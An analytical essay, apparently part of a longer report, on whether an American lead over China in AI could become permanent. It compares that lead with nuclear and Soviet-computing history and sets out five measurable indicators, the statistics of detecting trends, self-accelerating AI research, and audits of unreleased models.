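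Graylin thinks China is already competing this way. He says American companies are chasing a breakthrough while Chinese ones spread cheaper models through industry and abroad. Much of his evidence is download and user counts, which show that people have tried Chinese models. These counts don't measure how much the models have raised output, and a factory can gain very little from AI it has installed.

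The comparison with electricity, which people often cite to show that a lead in AI can't last, supports that conclusion only for leads in invention. A lead in using a technology can last for decades, as the Soviet Union's experience with computers shows. If AI follows this pattern, the country with a lasting lead may not be the one with the best models.

A temporary lead in using a general-purpose technology can be long enough to win a war, even if it doesn't give the leader permanent control. Britain's industrial lead eventually ended, but while it lasted, steam-powered warships helped Britain defeat China in the war of 1839 to 1842.

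The comparison with electricity is weakest if AI can speed up its own adoption. Companies took decades to rebuild factories around electric motors. But AI might write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, train the staff and eventually operate robots. Adoption might then take years instead of decades, and a lead in developing models would become a lead in using them much sooner.

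### What carries over from nuclear history

The four-year length of the US nuclear monopoly can't be used to predict how long an AI lead would last. It depended on how quickly one determined government found uranium and how close its scientists already were to a bomb. In a study that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is hard to draw lessons from a single case. The reasons the monopoly ended are more useful than its length. Once a leader shows that something works, rivals know it is worth paying for, and some of the leader's knowledge reaches them whatever it does. Both points apply to AI, probably more strongly, because AI companies sell their products and a copied model, unlike a copied bomb design, can be used without plutonium.

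This makes it reasonable to expect a capable follower to reach the leader's present level after some delay, but it doesn't show that the follower will catch up if the leader keeps improving. The remaining gap mattered less in the nuclear race once both sides could destroy each other, but it could matter a great deal in a direct contest between AI systems.

Nuclear history is poor evidence that a monopoly can be permanent, since the United States, the only country to have had one in nuclear weapons, lost it. But it doesn't rule out a permanent monopoly in AI. The United States never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, and nuclear weapons could not help design better ones, as AI might. A Manhattan Project for AI might bring AGI sooner, but the original project gives no reason to think it would keep others from following.

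## What evidence would show that the point of no return has been passed?

A lead has become permanent if it is widening, the widening sustains itself, and nothing the follower could do would reverse it. People who believe this has happened usually point to one trend, such as a growing gap in chips, but even a clear trend supports only part of the claim.

An observer can tell whether a lead is widening by measuring it several times, but has to find the cause to learn whether the widening sustains itself. Suppose the leader's compute triples every year because investors keep paying for chips, while the follower's doubles. The ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's grows by half every year, but only until the investors stop paying. If the leader's AI earned the money for the chips, the ratio could keep growing without the investors.

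No present measurement can settle whether a future response would reverse the widening. A government that says its rival can never catch up is predicting that every possible response will fail, including those nobody has thought of yet. No number of failed attempts can prove that prediction, though one success would disprove it. If a follower has tried to catch up ten times and failed each time, and every attempt has the same chance of success, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 26% chance that the next attempt works.

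Physical control of the follower by the leader would be the closest thing to proof that the point of no return has been passed. If the leader's soldiers occupied the follower's territory and its inspectors ran the follower's data centres, nobody would need to judge the follower's chances from trends. But this would show only that the follower can't catch up while the occupation lasts.

Governments can't wait for proof. In RAND's simulations, a follower's responses work best when they come early, and according to RAND's companion essay, by the time anyone is certain of the answer, it may be too late to change the outcome. Governments also need to decide in advance what they are looking for. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States had to be, none of them had a clear answer.

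### Five indicators

The table lists five things an observer could measure. Calendar lag shows whether the lead is widening, and compute and AI-caused acceleration help show why. The last two rows come closest to testing whether the follower could reverse it.

| Indicator | Counts for the claim | Counts against it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | It grows for several years on several different tests | It stays steady or shrinks | It reacts late when the leader speeds up, and release dates make it jump |
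| Relative growth of compute | The leader's share keeps rising, and income from AI pays for the chips | The follower's supply grows faster | Investors or export controls may be the cause, and either could change |
| Acceleration caused by AI research | The leader would speed up even with no more chips or staff, and its rival would not | Progress slows when chips or staff stop growing, or the rival speeds up as much | A new training method can look the same, and companies rate themselves |
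| Follower's progress after it loses access to the leader's models or chips | The lag grows by nearly a month every month and keeps growing | The lag soon stops growing | Stockpiles delay the effect, and substitutes take years to build |
| Failure to gain despite greater effort | The follower increases its effort faster than the leader and still falls behind | It narrows the gap | It may have spent the money badly, or its project may show nothing until it succeeds |

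News reports quote the calendar lag more than the other indicators, but it is slow to reflect a leader's acceleration. Suppose two developers move at the same steady speed, six months apart, and AI then makes the leader's research five times as fast. Three months later, the leader has made 15 months of ordinary progress and the follower has made three. The follower would now need 18 months at its old speed to reach the leader's level, instead of six. Yet the calendar lag is still six months, because the follower has just reached the level the leader was at six months earlier, before it sped up. The lag starts to grow only after another three months. In general, the capability gap widens as soon as the leader accelerates, but the calendar lag starts to grow only after a delay equal to its original length.

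*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares AI companies' definitions of a worrying acceleration. Anthropic looks for progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, where automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Google DeepMind's definition requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The paper proposes a common test that would fit both, which is met when a model causes AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. These definitions concern safety and don't compare a company with its rivals, so meeting one would not show that a lead was permanent. But as the example shows, a leader that met the common test while its rival carried on as before could triple the rival's catch-up time without changing the calendar lag.

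### How long a trend takes to show

Every measurement of the lag contains some error, because companies release models at irregular intervals and tests differ. Suppose someone measures the lag every quarter, and each measurement has an independent error of two months (one standard deviation). The standard error of the trend is

2/√S

where S is the sum of the squared distances, in years, between each measurement date and the average date. Nine quarterly measurements cover two years and give an S of 3.75, so the standard error is about 1.0 month a year. The table shows how it falls with time, and how likely the observer is to detect a slow or a fast trend at the usual 95% level.

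| Years of measurement | Measurements | Standard error (months a year) | Chance of detecting growth of 1 month a year | Chance of detecting growth of 6 months a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 7% | 66% |
| 2 | 9 | 1.0 | 16% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 13 | 0.6 | 39% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 17 | 0.4 | 71% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 21 | 0.3 | 93% | Over 99% |

After two years, the observer can't tell a lag that grows by one month a year from a steady one, but the growth would probably be visible after four. By then, a follower that began six months behind would be ten months behind, and RAND's advice to respond early would be hard to act on.

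Real measurements are probably worse than this. Epoch AI measured lags of four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, so an error of two months may be optimistic. The errors also aren't independent, because the same model can remain a country's best for several quarters. If each pair of neighbouring measurements shared one error, the standard error after four years would be nearly 0.6 instead of 0.4. Measuring every month wouldn't help much, since the observer would mostly be testing the same models again.

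The choice of index can reverse the forecast. In July 2026 the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 fitted trend lines to the scores of American and Chinese models on two indexes (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese models were about three months behind and on course to overtake in late 2027. On Epoch's index, they were about six months behind and would never catch up if the trends continued. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because it accounts for each test's difficulty. That is a good reason, but since the two forecasts disagree, a trend line on one index is weak evidence.

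Looking for a sudden acceleration is faster than waiting for a slow trend, but it produces many false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that combines many tests into one score and looks for a point where progress speeds up. On moderately noisy artificial data, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. But when the researchers gave it data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. Suppose progress doubles in speed in 10 periods out of 100 and the method detects all of them. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real.

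When the researchers applied the method to real models, they found that progress had been 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before. They link the faster progress after September 2024 to the spread of reasoning models, a new kind of algorithm. A real acceleration can therefore occur without AI improving itself.

### Does the widening sustain itself?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a self-sustaining loop as one that would speed up AI progress even if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. No leading company will stop buying chips and hiring people to test for such a loop, so researchers have to estimate what would happen if one did. Tadepalli adds that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the automation of AI research, or worked out what data they would need.

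The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether Burtsev's reproduction number R is above 1, meaning that improvements lead to larger ones. Burtsev points out that a company can progress quickly with R below 1 by spending more. R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing. If R is 1.1 and each development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 10% per cycle, so it takes more than three and a half years to double. To detect this, an observer would have to follow several cycles and estimate both how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of later research and how quickly further progress gets harder.

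Companies more often report how much they use AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for writing code had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the AI very useful, but it doesn't show how much the AI speeds up research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a result more closely related to research quality. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Better decisions should speed up research, unless the company has to wait for chips to carry them out.

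The most direct estimates are for a situation that hasn't arrived, in which AI does all the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates from past progress in three areas of AI, which suggest that a larger AI workforce would more than make up for diminishing returns. If nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The researchers call the evidence limited and say that present gains are below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Some of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have the best data but also an interest in how governments respond.

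Proof of a self-sustaining loop inside the leading company would not by itself show that its lead had become impossible to close. Its rival might have the same loop six months later, so an observer would have to measure both companies.

### The hidden frontier

All the public comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released. The true lag, counted from when each side first had a model of a given level, is

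true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

The public lag is the time between the leader's release of a model and the follower's release of a comparable one. If it is six months, and the leader waits three months before releasing a model while the follower waits one, the true lag is eight months. If the delays are reversed, the true lag is four months. A change in either side's delay also creates a false trend. If the leader starts to wait three months instead of one, the public lag falls by two months, and the follower seems to be catching up even if neither side's research has changed speed.

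Mythos Preview shows how long such a delay can be. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had a version of it by 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners. The public got a model with about the same estimated score, Fable 5, in June. For those three and a half months, anyone comparing only public models would have underestimated the American lead. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared in July. Chinese companies may also be hiding their best work, which would make the lead look larger than it is, but outsiders know even less about that.

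JPMorganChase argues that neither country's government nor its companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties. The state of the competition therefore stays hidden until an event reveals it, as the release of DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025. Mythos surprised people in the other direction, and some in China call it a "reverse DeepSeek".

Auditors could reveal a good deal about the leader. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report standard figures to regulators and independent auditors, including how each company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Without that breakdown, nobody can estimate well whether the research would sustain itself. They also suggest placing outside inspectors inside some companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.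 An inspector could test the best internal model and record how long the company waits to release it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its compute. It suggests that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps combining them into industry totals. Those totals would be enough to compare two countries, but they would hide a single company pulling away from the rest. Confidential evidence also does little to settle a public argument because readers can't check it, just as they can't check METR's estimate for Anthropic.

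Audits of American companies cover only one side. Unless China agreed to inspections, the US government would have to rely on intelligence to learn about unreleased Chinese models. Spies and satellites can help to count chips and data centres, but those counts don't show how good the training methods are. A stolen copy of a model would be much better evidence, since analysts could test it. Agencies can also reject correct information, as the CIA did in 1947 with the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld.

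### Two trials from history

An observer could have applied these indicators to the American atomic lead at the end of 1948 and to the lead over Soviet computing in the late 1970s. For the atomic case, the table lists uranium instead of compute.

| Indicator | Atomic lead, end of 1948 | Soviet computing, late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | For: it grew by a month every month, since the Soviet Union had no bomb | Unclear: estimates ranged from about 7 to 11 years |
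| Growth of the main input | For: the United States and Britain had bought nearly all the known uranium | For: American companies made far more computers and chips |
| Self-acceleration | Against: a bomb does not help to build the next one | Partly for: high output taught American chipmakers to make better chips |
| Progress after losing access | Unclear: the calcium shipments were a sign of progress | For: Soviet substitutes for banned parts were poor |
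| Failure despite greater effort | Apparently for: more than three years as the state's highest priority had produced no bomb | Partly for: the Ryad project fell far short of its plan |

Simply counting the indicators would have given the wrong answer in 1948, when three of the five seemed to show that the Soviet Union was falling further behind for good. It tested a bomb eight months later. A bomb project produces nothing that outsiders can easily see until it succeeds, so the lag and the apparent failure would have looked the same whether the project was hopeless or nearly finished. The CIA made much the same mistake even with secret information. Three weeks after the test, it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

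An observer in 1948 who required evidence for all three statements would have correctly concluded that the point of no return had not been passed. The American lead was widening as the stockpile grew, but the widening was not self-sustaining. The United States could still have made its lead permanent by force, and an observer could not have foreseen this from the five indicators without also knowing what Truman intended.

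The indicators are more reliable for Soviet computing, except for the most quoted one, the estimated lag in years. The CIA put the lag at 11 years in 1971, roughly ten in 1977 and about seven in 1980, but it compared different things each time. An analyst who drew a line through those figures would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up by about five months a year. In 1985, the CIA estimated that Soviet mainframes were still seven to eight years behind. The other indicators all pointed at least partly to a lasting lead, and the Soviet Union had not closed it when it broke up in 1991.

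That outcome confirms a prediction that the lead would last, but it doesn't show that the lead was impossible to close, because the Soviet government never gave computers the priority it had given the bomb. Even in hindsight, historians can't say whether the Soviet Union had passed a point of no return. The result also applies only to the Soviet Union, since Japanese companies overtook the same American industry in memory chips.

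### The indicators applied to AI

The table applies the five indicators to the American lead over China in late 2026. An indicator is "met" if the evidence fits a lead that is becoming permanent, and "unmet" if the required evidence has not appeared.

| Indicator | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar lag is growing | Unknown | Tests disagree about the direction |
| The leader's compute is growing faster | Met | The American advantage in chips is probably still increasing |
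| AI research sustains its own acceleration | Unmet | Present gains seem to be below the threshold |
| The follower falls back after losing access | Unknown | Nobody has cut China off completely |
| The follower fails to gain despite greater effort | Unmet | China's effort has not grown faster than America's |

In 2026, observers reached opposite conclusions about the lag within months of each other. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's trend lines showed a widening gap in the spring, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed fairly constant. Stanford HAI wrote that the gap had almost closed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Not all of these sources are neutral. The Decoder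 says CAISI, an American government body, probably has a political agenda, and China Daily, whose *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the 3% gap, is a state newspaper.

According to Epoch, China's lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, which is evidence against a widening lead before 2026. If the leading models did begin to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, and China had kept its old pace, its lag would have grown to well over a year by the end of 2025. Chinese developers must therefore have sped up too. They may have done so by copying, in which case the steady lag is weak evidence of how they would manage alone.

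The American advantage in compute is growing, but much of that growth comes from export controls and investors' money. A new president could change the controls, and a fall in share prices could reduce the investment. Evidence that the growth sustains itself would have to show American companies paying for their new chips mainly out of what they earn from AI.

American private investment in AI has pulled further ahead of China's, so China's relative effort has fallen, unless state money made up the difference. "Unmet" in the table therefore means that nobody has run the test.

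Cutting off a follower's access could give the quickest answer. Suppose the leader keeps a steady speed and a follower that has been keeping pace loses half its rate of progress when the leader cuts it off. Its lag then grows by six months a year, and quarterly measurements have a two-in-three chance of detecting this within a year. If the follower loses only a fifth of its rate of progress, the lag grows by 2.4 months a year, and similar odds of detection take about two years. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the autumn of 2026. If Chinese developers depended on those chips for half of their progress, the effect should probably be visible by the end of 2027. If the lag hasn't grown by then, they may have needed the chips less than Washington thought or found others.
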